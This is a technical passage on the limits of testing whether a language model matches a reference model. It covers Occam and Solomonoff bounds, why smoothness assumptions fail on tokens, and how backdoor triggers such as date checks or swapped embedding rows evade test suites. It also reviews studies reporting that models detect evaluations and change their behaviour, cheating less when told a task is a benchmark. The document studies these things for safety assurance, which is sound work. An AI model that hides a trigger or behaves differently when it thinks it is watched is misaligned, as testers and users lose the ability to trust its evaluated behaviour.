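ε = [(B + 1) · ln 2 + ln 20] / N.

With 95% confidence, then, every h in the class that passes all the tests disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs from D. Here ln 20 is the 3 in the rule of three, and the other term is the price of covering the whole class at once. After a million agreeing tests, the bounds are as follows:

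| What the tester assumes about h | Largest disagreement rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Chosen before the tests were drawn | 0.0003% |
| At most 80 bits | 0.006% |
| At most 1,000 bits | 0.07% |
| At most 100,000 bits | 6.9% |
| At most 16 billion bits (a billion 16-bit parameters) | No bound |

For 16 billion bits, the formula gives about 11,000, which is useless because no rate can exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 1.1 trillion tests, or about 35 years at a thousand tests a second.

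The extra term is useful when the builder of h may have read the suite. The rule of three doesn't apply to such an h, but the Occam bound does, as long as h belongs to the class. A builder with 16 billion bits can defeat a million tests. A table of 40-bit fingerprints of the tests takes 40 million bits, which 2.5 million parameters can hold. The candidate h can behave like f on any prompt whose fingerprint is in the table and differently on all others. Only about one in a million untested prompts would match a fingerprint in the table. A builder with only 1,000 bits has no room for such a table.

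A limit of 1,000 bits is more realistic than it sounds, because the tester knows f before drawing the tests and can use a language in which f is a built-in command. The description of h then covers only the changes to f. Instead of choosing one limit for all candidates, the tester can also give each h a bound that depends on its own length. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes the Occam bound as a way to divide a "confidence budget", here the 5% risk of error, among the functions. If no program is the beginning of another, a program of L bits can receive a share 2^(−L) of the budget, because these shares add up to at most 1.

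The proof uses only the number of functions, not their simplicity. A list of 2^1000 very complicated functions, fixed in advance, would get almost the same bound as the programs of up to 1,000 bits. Blumer and colleagues made this kind of argument well known in *Occam's Razor*, which is sometimes cited as proving more than it does. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out that the earlier paper doesn't show that we should prefer a simple hypothesis to a complex one when both fit the data. Showing that would take a further assumption, such as that training is more likely to produce simple functions.

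The bound also allows h to differ from f on rare inputs. If f is a language model and h may change it by 1,000 bits, an exception for a 50-token passage of ordinary text takes about 145 bits, plus the extra line of code. Two different short programs, unlike two different low-degree polynomials on binary inputs, don't have to disagree on any minimum share of inputs.

### Compression bounds for language models

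Machine-learning researchers use the Occam bound to limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. The training examples take the place of the test suite, and the correct answers take the place of f. A trained model usually makes some errors even on its training examples, so the bound adds a penalty to the average training loss. Qiu and colleagues state the basic form. If the loss on each example lies between 0 and Δ, the average loss on new data exceeds the average on n independent training examples by at most

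Δ · √[(L · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)],

with probability at least 1 − δ, where L is the length of the model's code in bits. For an error rate, Δ is 1. With 1,000 bits, a million examples and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 1.9 percentage points, compared with the 0.07% for perfect agreement. Allowing errors on the examples makes the bound shrink with the square root of n instead of with n.

For a whole language model, L is in the billions, so the bound is informative only if the model compresses well and there are a huge number of examples. Finzi and colleagues count each training token as an example, using a version of the bound that doesn't require tokens to be independent. They work through a typical case with 20 training tokens per parameter, three bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000. The training loss is about 2 nats, and the bound limits the loss on new tokens to about 1.8 nats more,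 or 3.8 nats in total. Guessing tokens at random gives a loss of about 11 nats, so the bound is informative in this case.

The code of Qiu and colleagues is shorter and gives the best bounds so far for language models with a billion or more parameters. These bounds are better than those from an idealised comparison in which storing each parameter in four bits loses no accuracy. They also improve as models grow, because larger models need fewer bits per parameter.

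These results limit the average loss in predicting the next token, in contexts like those of the training data. Finzi and colleagues caution that their bound covers only token-by-token prediction, and that the quality of generated text may matter more. An average over billions of tokens would also hardly change if the model behaved differently on one prompt.

Fine-tuned models can have much shorter codes, because only the update to a fixed base model counts. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, train a model with 4 billion parameters by rewarding correct answers. They then transfer what it learned to a copy of the base model through a very small update, whose numbers can take only five values. The accuracy they can guarantee on new problems is within 6–11% of the model's measured accuracy in mathematics, programming,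 general knowledge and database queries.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, go further with models that judge whether another model's responses are safe. They adapt a judge with 8 billion parameters using 32 two-bit numbers and one shared 16-bit scale, or 80 bits in total. By the formula above, 10,000 labelled examples would give a penalty of about 5 percentage points. Lamb and colleagues use a tighter version of the formula.

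Both results are about averages over one distribution. Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds fail if the problems in deployment come from a different distribution, unless labelled examples from that distribution are available. Lamb and colleagues require the model being judged, its system prompt and the distribution of prompts to stay the same. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) notes that a bound for a compressed model may not hold for the original. Compressing h to obtain a bound could remove a rare trigger that is still present in the original h that people use.

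A tester who can draw fresh tests after h is final doesn't need compression. Zhu and colleagues note that the penalty for description length disappears when the model doesn't depend on the sample, leaving only ordinary sampling error.

### Solomonoff's bound on total error

Ray Solomonoff used description length to bound prediction errors without assuming that the data are independent random draws. His predictor receives a sequence one bit at a time. It gives each L-bit program a weight of 2^(−L) and predicts the next bit by a weighted vote among the programs whose output matches the sequence so far. Nobody can run it exactly, because its probabilities are uncomputable.

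Suppose that a program of k bits generates the true sequence. Its weight guarantees that the predictor gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2^(−k). This probability is the product of p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, the probabilities that the predictor gave to each bit that actually came next. Taking logarithms shows that the sum of all the terms ln(1/pₙ) is at most k · ln 2. Since 1 − p is never larger than ln(1/p), the errors 1 − pₙ satisfy

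(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + (1 − p₃) + … ≤ k · ln 2.

*Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) states this result with an added constant that depends on the programming language. For a sequence with a 1,000-bit program, the errors add up to at most 693 plus the constant, however long the sequence is. If the source is random, a similar bound holds for the expected sum of squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls Solomonoff's theorem the key justification for using his method on long sequences of low complexity.

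The bound limits the predictor's total error but not when the errors occur. Suppose a tester compares h with f on one prompt after another, writing 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and the first 10^100 results are 0 and all later results are 1. A very short program generates this sequence, so the total error is small. But after a billion 0s the predictor is almost certain that the next result will be 0, and it stays almost certain until the results change. The bound guarantees that the predictor will then adapt after few mistakes, but h will already have misbehaved.

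The results also depend on the prompts. If h differs from f whenever a prompt mentions Zanzibar, a program that generates the sequence of matches and mismatches must also encode when users mention Zanzibar. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour ones, where the rule is simple but the films are complex to describe realistically. They prove a bound that depends only on the rule. If a k-bit program computes the rule within a fixed time limit, the squared errors in predicting its outputs sum to at most the order of k³ · (log k)⁴. For k = 1,000, k³ alone is a billion. The sum of the unsquared errors can grow slowly without limit, even for a rule that always outputs 0, though a modified predictor avoids this.

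*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives an upper bound on the error that can still occur after a given number of observations. The bound is roughly the description length of the source given everything observed so far, plus a correction. If h differs from f only on a prompt that hasn't come up yet, the matches so far contain no information about that prompt, so the bound still includes the full length of the exception's description.

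## Why do these restrictions lose their force on token inputs?

Lipschitz constants, analyticity and polynomial degree all limit how a function can vary between nearby inputs. But a language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, and there is no text halfway between two prompts that differ in one token. There are finitely many prompts up to any fixed length, each separated from all the others. Every function on such a set is Lipschitz for some constant and matches some polynomial, which is also analytic.

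### Every function on a finite set qualifies

Replacing each token with its embedding turns every prompt of n tokens into a point in a high-dimensional space. Let δ be the distance between the two closest prompts, and let g be any function on these prompts with values between −M and M. Two values of g differ by at most 2M, and different prompts are at least δ apart, so g has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2M/δ. If M = 10 and δ = 1, a limit of L = 20 permits every such function, including one that equals 10 on a single prompt and −10 on all the others.

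For polynomials, choose a prompt z and multiply together the factors

|x − y|² / |z − y|²,

one for every prompt y other than z. The product equals 1 at z and 0 at every other prompt. Multiplying it by g(z), and adding up the results for all z, gives a polynomial that equals g on every prompt.

That polynomial has an enormous degree, but one of lower degree also works. Almost any weighted sum of an embedding's coordinates gives each of the V tokens in the vocabulary a different number. A polynomial of degree V − 1 in that number can equal 1 for one chosen token and 0 for the rest. The product of n such polynomials, one for each position, equals 1 for a single prompt and 0 for all others, and has degree n(V − 1). For prompts of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, a degree limit of 100 million therefore excludes nothing. Lower limits exclude some functions, but a trigger that requires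 particular tokens in three particular positions needs a degree of at most 300,000 and affects only a V^(−3) share of prompts.

The identity theorem doesn't help either, because it needs the points where two models agree to accumulate somewhere, and prompts are at least δ apart. Two analytic models could agree on every prompt anyone can type and still differ at points between those prompts.

Assuming only that h is Lipschitz, analytic or polynomial does not restrict its behaviour on text. To restrict it, the tester must also assume a specific bound, such as a Lipschitz constant below 2M/δ or a polynomial degree below n(V − 1), and have grounds to believe that bound. Description length avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on distances between inputs, but it still allows exceptions in other ways.

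### What happens between two tokens?

One could reply that the network accepts any vector in place of an embedding, not only the isolated points that represent tokens, and that its output varies continuously with that vector. The Lipschitz bound then applies to the network as it does to any other function on a continuous space, and prompts are some of the points in that space.

The bound is correct, but it is useful only if L times the distance between tokens is small. Suppose f and h agree exactly on a tested prompt, where the answers "yes" and "no" have equal logits. An untested prompt replaces one token with a neighbour at distance 1. In f, the logit for "yes" rises by 5 and the logit for "no" falls by 5, so "yes" leads by 10. In h the opposite happens, and "no" leads by 10. Each logit moves by only 5, so a limit of L = 5 on each logit permits both models. At standard settings, a model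 choosing between the two answers picks one with a lead of 10 about 22,000 times as often as the other, so f and h give opposite answers almost every time.

If "yes" led by 10 on the tested prompt, any L above 5 would let "no" overtake it, but a full reversal would require L = 10.

The distance of 1 is only an example. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, counted how many tokens lie within each distance of a given token. In GPT-2, the growth of this count changes at distances of 3.8 and 4.0 around the dollar sign, and at about 3.9 around the cent sign. For a neighbour at distance 3.8, L = 1.32 is enough for the reversal in the example. Around the # sign, the count grows roughly as the 53rd power of the distance. Where this rate holds, a 10% increase in distance multiplies the count by about 150, so very few tokens are much closer than the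 rest.

These distances have no meaning without L. An engineer could halve every embedding and have the network double it again as its first step. Every answer would stay the same, but the distances would halve and L would double. When one token replaces another, the output can change by at most L times the distance between their embeddings, and this rescaling leaves that product unchanged.

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, examined how models handle vectors between tokens. They blended the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" in varying proportions and put each blend in place of the star in "Are ★ red?". As the proportions changed, the answer of Llama 3, an open language model, moved smoothly from "yes" to "no". The model is continuous here, yet its answer reverses between the two tokens. A tester who set L low enough to rule out such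 reversals would also rule out Llama 3, which has to give different answers about apples and bananas.

A model's outputs at two tokens don't determine its outputs between them either. Llama 3 and several other models output "green" for some blends of two fruit tokens when prompted for the fruit's most common colour, although the two tokens themselves give "red" and "yellow".

Marro and colleagues also varied how much a token counts. A transformer's attention step adds up contributions from the tokens in the prompt, and they multiplied some of these by a number below 1, which they call the token's duration. One prompt contained "apple" four times and a question about how many fruits were mentioned. As they shortened the four tokens, Llama 3's answer went from 4 to 3, 2 and then 1. Across 200 such counting tasks, the models gave on average 190% more distinct answers than they would have if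 duration made no difference. The experiments are good evidence that trained models respond in an orderly way to inputs that no user can type, but they don't establish an upper limit on how much the output can change between inputs that users can type.

### Do token embeddings lie on a smooth surface?

If the embeddings lay on a smooth surface with few dimensions, called a manifold, the tests would have to cover only that surface, and the exponent in the count (L/ε)^d would be smaller. Much research on neural networks assumes that data lie near such a surface.

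The assumption that tokens lie on a smooth surface also excludes nothing unless it sets a numerical limit on bending, because a smooth surface that can bend sharply enough can pass through any finite set of points. Robinson and colleagues therefore tested for a manifold with limited bending. Near a point on a manifold of dimension k, the number of tokens within a distance r should grow like r^k. This gives a straight line of slope k on a log-log plot, so a significant change of slope is evidence against such a manifold.

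| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens where the test rejects a manifold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 |

The rejections affect only about 0.1% of each vocabulary, but the test can't confirm a manifold around the remaining tokens. The estimated dimension also varies too widely for a single small d to serve for the whole vocabulary. At short distances in GPT-2, it is 20 or less for a quarter of the tokens and 531 or more for another quarter. Robinson and colleagues had to estimate curvature from graphs. They say the embeddings might lie on a manifold with high curvature if they underestimated it, but such a manifold would help a tester little more than no manifold at all.

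They also predict that prompts containing the irregular tokens will produce less stable answers, but leave experiments on this to future work. Even a perfectly smooth surface would help a tester only by reducing d. The tokens would still be isolated points on it, and the limit on L would still have to come from another source.

### A token that no test contains

Sontag proved that 2r + 1 random tests are enough for an analytic model with r parameters. The result depends on each test removing one dimension from the set of suites that fail. Token inputs are isolated points, which have dimension zero, so tests on them have no dimension to remove.

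The theorem fails in a simple example. A language model's embedding table has one row of parameters for each token. Suppose that "insulin" is a single token that appears in no test. A builder copies f and replaces the row for "insulin" with the row for "aspirin". The new model h answers every question about insulin as f would answer the same question about aspirin, but it matches f exactly on every test.

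A larger suite doesn't help if none of its prompts contain "insulin". If each position can hold any of 100,000 tokens, about 99% of all 1,000-token prompts don't contain it. A tester could run every one of those prompts, far more than 2r + 1, and learn nothing about that row.

Some models, including GPT-2, also use the embedding table to compute their output logits, so changing the row for "insulin" changes the logit for "insulin" as the next token. A tester who measures exact logits would notice this, but one who sees only the generated text might not, because "insulin" is rarely a likely next word after prompts about other subjects.

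A test suite can easily include every token, since a hundred prompts of 1,000 tokens have room for a vocabulary of 100,000. But one appearance may not determine the values in a token's embedding row, particularly if the tester sees only text. Tests can also miss other parameters entirely. GPT-2 has a separate learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions, so if the longest test has 500 tokens, the vectors for the last 524 positions have no effect on any test.

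A white-box tester can avoid the problem by bypassing the embedding table and feeding vectors directly into the network. The input space is then connected again for each prompt length. If the activations are analytic and h belongs to the known family, exact agreement on 2r + 1 random inputs shows that the two networks compute the same function of their input vectors, where r now excludes the table's entries. The tester can compare the tables separately, row by row, which takes about 39 million numbers for GPT-2. If neither comparison finds a difference, the models agree on every prompt of that length, including prompts with tokens that no test contained.

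Like the theorem, this procedure requires exact measurement. It can also reject a harmless candidate, because h might differ from f on a blend of apples and bananas but on no real prompt. And it covers only the network, so it would miss code that reads the user's text first and sends some prompts to a different model.

Moving from tokens to vectors increases the number of tests that a Lipschitz guarantee requires. In GPT-2, the vectors for ten tokens have 7,680 coordinates in total. If the vectors fill a cube, getting a better guarantee than a single test at the center provides takes at least 2^7680 tests, or about 10^2312. There are only about 10^47 ten-token prompts, so testing every prompt would take far fewer tests.

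### Counting edits instead

The tester could measure distance in edits instead of using embeddings. The simplest such measure, Hamming distance, is the number of positions where two prompts of equal length have different tokens. If each logit in f and h changes by at most L per substitution, and the models agree on a test prompt, then their logits differ by at most 2Lk on any prompt k substitutions away from it.

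But a single substitution can change the correct answer. A model should answer "yes" when asked whether 97 is prime and "no" when asked about 91, which is 7 × 13. If f favors the correct answer by 10 logits in both cases, at least one of the two logits must change by 10 or more, so L is at least 10. The bound then allows each logit in h to differ from the same logit in f by 20 after one substitution, which is more than enough to reverse the answer.

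von Strauss used Hamming distance to measure how far a model's hidden state moves per substitution, but he was interested in the least it moves, because a small movement brings two prompts close to having the same state. His estimates for Llama-3 and Qwen models shrink as prompts get longer. A tester needs the most that an output can move, and a lower limit on movement gives no information about that.

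A tester could instead limit how much the difference h − f changes per substitution, since f and h may respond to 91 in the same way. That assumption could be true with a small constant even if both models are very sensitive to single words. The trouble is that few prompts are close to a test. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the number of prompts that differ from a given 1,000-token prompt in exactly five positions is about

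C(1000, 5) · (10⁵)⁵ ≈ 8 × 10³⁷.

Prompts with fewer than five substitutions add very little, so about 10^38 of the 10^5000 possible prompts lie within five substitutions of a given test. Even if a certificate ruled out any failure within that distance of each test, covering every prompt would take at least 10^4962 tests.

Even with a billion tests, most prompts differ from every test in almost every position. The chance that a random prompt has the same token as a given test in four or more positions is about 4 × 10^(−10), so the chance that this happens for any of a billion tests is at most about 0.4. At least 59% of all prompts therefore match each test in no more than three of 1,000 positions. For those prompts, k in the bound is at least 997.

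Inserting one word at the start of a prompt shifts every later token, so two similar texts can have a very large Hamming distance. Allowing insertions and deletions as well as substitutions corrects this, but fewer than 10^42 prompts can be reached from the original in five edits.

Nearly all of the 10^5000 prompts are gibberish, and a tester may care only about ordinary text. Finzi and colleagues give a typical loss for language models of about 2 nats per token, which implies on the order of 10^869 typical texts of 1,000 tokens. Even if all 10^38 prompts around each test were typical texts, covering all 10^869 would take about 10^831 tests.

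### The same problem in ordinary software

Software engineers made this argument long before language models existed. In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American programme to shoot down nuclear missiles. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he explained why he thought nobody could trust the software the programme would need.

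In his first essay, Parnas compares software with older kinds of engineering. Continuous functions describe the behaviour of a bridge or an analogue circuit, so small changes in the input cause correspondingly small changes in the output, and the system "can contain no hidden surprises". Engineers can analyse such a system mathematically and use tests to check that its parts stay within their normal range. Early digital devices weren't continuous, but they had few enough states for engineers to test them all. Computer hardware has a vast number of states, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively one at a time. Parnas argues that software has far too many states to test, little repetition, and no continuity to connect one state with the next.

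Hamlet's *Continuity in Software Systems* applies the comparison to testing. An engineer who wants to know whether a lever will break can measure the stress at several loads and rely on continuity for the loads in between. Hamlet adds that the engineer needs more than continuity, something like a Lipschitz condition.

The computers of F-22 fighters failed in February 2007 when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line. In Bushnell's (2011) simplified diagram of the fault, the software compares the old longitude with the new one and crashes if they differ by more than one degree. The aircraft moved smoothly, but their longitude jumped from one end of the scale to the other. No number of test flights on one side of the line would have revealed the fault.

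However, *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman) shows that many everyday programs are continuous or even Lipschitz, and gives a mostly automatic method for verifying these properties. For a program that calculates a square root or controls a valve, a tester may therefore have good reason to infer behavior between tested inputs.

Parnas's objection still applies to neural networks, even though they are continuous. The polynomial construction for prompts also works for the states of a program, so a smooth function can match any program on any finite set of states. A tester needs to know how much the output can change between neighbouring inputs that can actually occur.

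Every function on the whole numbers is continuous under the usual definition, because that definition lets us consider only inputs within, say, 0.5 of a given number, and no other whole number is that close. One of the definitions in Hamlet's talk, which he credits to Rosenfeld, is stricter. It requires the inputs considered to include the neighbouring whole numbers and, in effect, allows the output to change by at most 1 from each number to the next. The function f(x) = x meets this condition, but 2x does not.

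Hamlet names chess programs, compilers and other programs that process characters as software with an inherently discontinuous specification. A compiler has to reject a program if a single bracket is missing, and a language model asked whether that program will compile has to answer no.

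## Why is a date check compatible with all of these restrictions?

The F-22 computers failed because of a condition on a single number, the longitude. A condition on the date is just as simple. Suppose that h equals f before 1 January 2030 and another model, q, from then on. In the simplest case, q is a copy of f that adds 10 to the logit for "no" for every prompt. A lead of 5 for "yes" in December 2029 then becomes a lead of 5 for "no" in January.

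### The price under each measure

An analytic function can't switch instantly, but it can come very close. Let t be the time in days since that midnight, negative beforehand, and let

h = f + (q − f) · 1/(1 + e^(−50t)).

The fraction is a sigmoid gate, which rises from almost 0 to almost 1 within a few hours of midnight. If f and q are analytic, so is h. One day before that midnight, the gate is about 2 × 10^(−22), so h adds 2 × 10^(−21) to the logit for "no". Standard 64-bit arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding this to a logit of 12.3 leaves it unchanged. With exact arithmetic, one test on that day would reveal the difference. A year before, a tester would need almost 8,000 decimal places to see it.

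At its steepest, this gate adds 125 logits per day to the Lipschitz constant. f must also change quickly, because its answer to "Is it Sunday?" has to reverse at midnight. If the correct answer leads by 10 logits both half an hour before midnight and half an hour after, at least one logit changes by 10 within that hour, a rate of 240 per day. A limit that f satisfies therefore leaves room for the gate on questions whose answers don't depend on the time.

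If every test has the same date, h doesn't need a gate. Let s be the number of days since the test date, and let h add 0.1 · s to f's logit for "no". This difference is zero on every test, has degree 1 and a slope of only 0.1 per day, and reaches 10 after 100 days. A limit on degree helps only if the tester varies the date. If h − f has degree at most d in the date, and the two models agree on a prompt on d + 1 different dates, then they agree on that prompt on every date.

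When the date is one field of the input, the gate depends on that field alone, so the difference of 10 logits has interaction order one. If q − f combines up to k positions of the prompt, the order is at most k + 1. If the prompt instead contains the date as six digits, such as 300101 for 1 January 2030, a check for an arbitrary starting day may need all six. The check for 1 January 2030 or later needs only the first, because a date between 2000 and 2099 falls in 2030 or later exactly when that digit is at least 3.

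A century has 36,525 days, so specifying one of them takes log₂ 36,525, or about 15 bits. A single 16-bit parameter can store that, whereas an exception for one arbitrary prompt of 1,000 tokens takes about 16,600 bits. The description of h must also include the date comparison and the rule for q. A rule that adds 10 to a logit takes one short line, though the rule for an unrelated q could be very long.

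The Occam bound still holds for a change as short as a date check, but only for inputs from the test distribution D. If the tester drew all the tests in 2026, D contains no prompt from 2030.

### Grue, and which features are basic

Fifteen bits specify only the day. The number of bits needed for the whole check depends on what f already computes. If f works out the current date to answer questions, h can refer to that result and needs no code of its own for reading dates. The same applies to conditions that would be long to write from scratch. A program that recognises safety tests from raw text might need a great many bits. But if f already has an internal feature that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, h only has to name that feature, which takes 20 bits if there are a million to choose from.

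The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show how much depends on the starting vocabulary. An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a fixed time T, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before T. Every emerald people have examined so far is green and, if T is still in the future, also grue. The same observations therefore support both the prediction that the next emerald found after T will be green and the prediction that it will be blue.

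Goodman argued that "grue" is not more complicated than "green" just because its definition mentions a time. He defined "bleen" with the two colours exchanged. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if observed before T, and otherwise bleen, so their definition of "green" would mention a time.

Description length by itself gives no reason to consider f simpler than h, because which one is shorter depends on the language. Suppose h equals f until 2030 and q afterwards, and h′ equals q until 2030 and f afterwards. In a language where f and q are built-in commands, h takes about 15 bits more than f, plus a line of code. In a language where h and h′ are built in, f is "h until 2030, then h′", and f needs the extra 15 bits. The translator between the two languages contains little besides the date.

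Goodman's own solution was to favor "green" because people have long used it in successful predictions and have never used "grue". A tester can likewise insist on a language in which f is basic. But if the question is how small a change would turn f into h, the relevant vocabulary is the set of features f already computes, which researchers can investigate by experiment.

### When the tester can set the date

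A date check is easy to find if the tester controls the date. Running one prompt with every date in a century takes 36,525 tests, or 37 seconds at a thousand tests a second. If q differs from f only on some prompts, the tester can run a suite of 10,000 prompts with every date, which takes about four days at the same rate. If the change stays on once it starts, the tester only needs to run the suite once more, with the date set to the last day of the century.

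The date check survives testing if the suite holds the date fixed. It can also survive if the model infers the date from something other than the field the tester changes, such as news stories in the prompt. In both cases the trigger is absent from the tests, and Srivastava proves how badly this can mislead a passive tester estimating the average harm in deployment.

Let ε be the probability that a test contains the trigger, and δ the probability that a prompt in deployment does. Measure the harm of each answer from 0 to 1, and let H be the amount by which the trigger raises h's average harm. Srivastava's bound states that after N tests, for at least one of f and h, the expected error of any estimate is at least

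(δH/4) · (1 − ε)^N.

If the trigger never occurs in testing, ε = 0 and the bound is δH/4, however many tests the tester runs.

Other proofs in this preprint contain visible errors. In a theorem about white-box testers, Srivastava tries one sample size, finds that it is too small and substitutes another in the middle of the proof. In an extension to triggers with weaker effects, he assumes that a quantity is at least c and then treats it as at most c. The passive bound, however, has a short independent proof:

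1. The average harm of f in deployment is some number R, and that of h is R + δH.
2. With probability (1 − ε)^N, no test contains the trigger. The tester then sees the same results from both models and has to give the same estimate for both.
3. Any single estimate has errors for the two models that add up to at least δH, because the true values are that far apart.
4. The two expected errors therefore add up to at least δH · (1 − ε)^N, and the larger of them is at least half of that.

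This gives (δH/2) · (1 − ε)^N, which is twice Srivastava's figure. When ε = 0, the constant 1/2 can't be improved, because a tester who always guesses R + δH/2 is wrong by exactly δH/2 for both models.

In the date example, suppose that f is harmless and h always causes the maximum harm from 2030 on. For deployment in 2030, δ = 1 and H = 1. If all the tests take place before 2030, Srivastava's bound is 0.25 and the direct argument's is 0.5. A tester who ran no tests and guessed 0.5 would do as well. If only one test in a thousand had a date in 2030 or later, the direct argument's bound would fall to 0.18 after 1,000 tests and to about 0.00002 after 10,000.

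Srivastava states a bound of (εH/4) · (1 − Nε) for adaptive testers. He scatters the trigger over the input space at random, so every prompt has the same chance ε of containing it. A date check doesn't fit this assumption, because a tester who can set the date knows which field to vary. He also argues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are triggers that no efficient black-box tester can find even if every prompt in deployment contains one. In his framework, white-box testers can do better if they have a detector for the trigger, but their estimate also needs samples from deployment, and samples from 2030 won't be available until then.

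Srivastava lists architectural constraints among the safeguards needed for worst-case assurance when black-box tests can't provide it, but he leaves open whether any architecture or training procedure can provably stop a model from conditioning its behaviour on such a hidden variable. None of the restrictions examined so far prevents this unless its limit is strict enough to exclude the gate. Removing the date field wouldn't remove dates from the text. He also cautions that his bounds are for worst-case models and don't imply that ordinary trained models behave this way.

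### Language models represent dates

Whether a date check adds little complexity to a real language model depends on whether the model already represents the current date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measures in two ways which year a model treats as the present. The first uses verb tense. A model is likely to continue "In 1960 there" with "was", and to use "will" if the year is far in the future. The model's implied present is the year at which the past tense stops being more likely. Across 13 models without instruction training, it was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data.

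In one of them, OLMo2-7B, a single direction in the activations encoded whether a year was past or future. When van Adrichem and colleagues replaced the value along that direction with the value from a prompt about another year, the tense changed to match. A condition such as "this year is later than the training data" could therefore depend on one number the network already computes.

The second measure is the year the model gives when asked what year it is. A system prompt, the text that an operator places before the conversation, changed this stated year for 94.6% of 351 target years, but changed the year implied by verb tense in only 1.7% of cases. Fine-tuning and direct edits to the weights also failed to move both together. So a tester who writes "2031" in the system prompt usually changes the stated year but rarely the year implied by verb tense. The year implied by verb tense doesn't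 advance while a model is in use, so h can't detect from it alone that 2030 has arrived. But it gives the model a reference point for judging whether the events in a prompt are recent.

Models may also retain traces of when they learned something. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on six sets of information in sequence. A linear classifier trained on the model's activations could tell the first set from the last with over 90% accuracy, even for names the classifier hadn't seen.

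A tester who moves the date forward to look for a date check may give the model a reason to conclude that it is in a test. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a user of Google's Gemini 3 Pro reports that the model often treats real news from 2026 as fiction. In one case it took the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as evidence that it was being tested. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a similar reaction to a system prompt with the date 18 November 2025. Both dates were correct. These are individual conversations, but Google DeepMind has since studied the confusion with 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026, and traced it mostly to the responses used in fine-tuning.

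### Language models recognise tests

A model could instead check whether the prompt is a test, which requires no date. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a feature that distinguishes tests from real use in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They found a direction in the activations by comparing 16 pairs of prompts in which the model was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. They then used this direction to separate real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark. In each model's best layer, a random benchmark question scored as more test-like than a random conversation over 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

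That is a modest result, and benchmark questions differ from real conversations in style and subject as well as in purpose. But the direction already separated the two kinds of prompt in models without instruction training, and pushing activations along it made several models more likely to write that they were in a test. Without that push, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model thought it was in a test, so reading the answers would not have revealed the feature.

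Commercial models mention being evaluated more often. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared six models' behaviour in a safety test and in similar real programming tasks. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use. OpenAI says that the ability to recognise tests grows with each generation of models. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the American level within months.

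Developers now report the problem in their system cards, which describe a model's safety testing. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did. It also reported significant rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which the model didn't always put into words. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh such results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested Astra before its release. According to Transformer, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because it recognised tests so often.

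Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is some evidence that it can. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they were more aware of being evaluated. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that invites cheating. Adding one line that called the task part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. The same line barely changed its predecessor's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. These results come from a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

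Anthropic also suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, according to the system card that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic notes a more innocent explanation, that the model may use the same representations to recognise real attempts at misuse.

The effect can also go the other way. All six models in Hsu and Arnesen's study did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the test cases only approximately matched the real ones. The test measured whether models respect warnings. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed this, and in 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions.

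Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for test awareness linked to a concrete choice in Claude Mythos 5.2, and found it in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card has almost no information on how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

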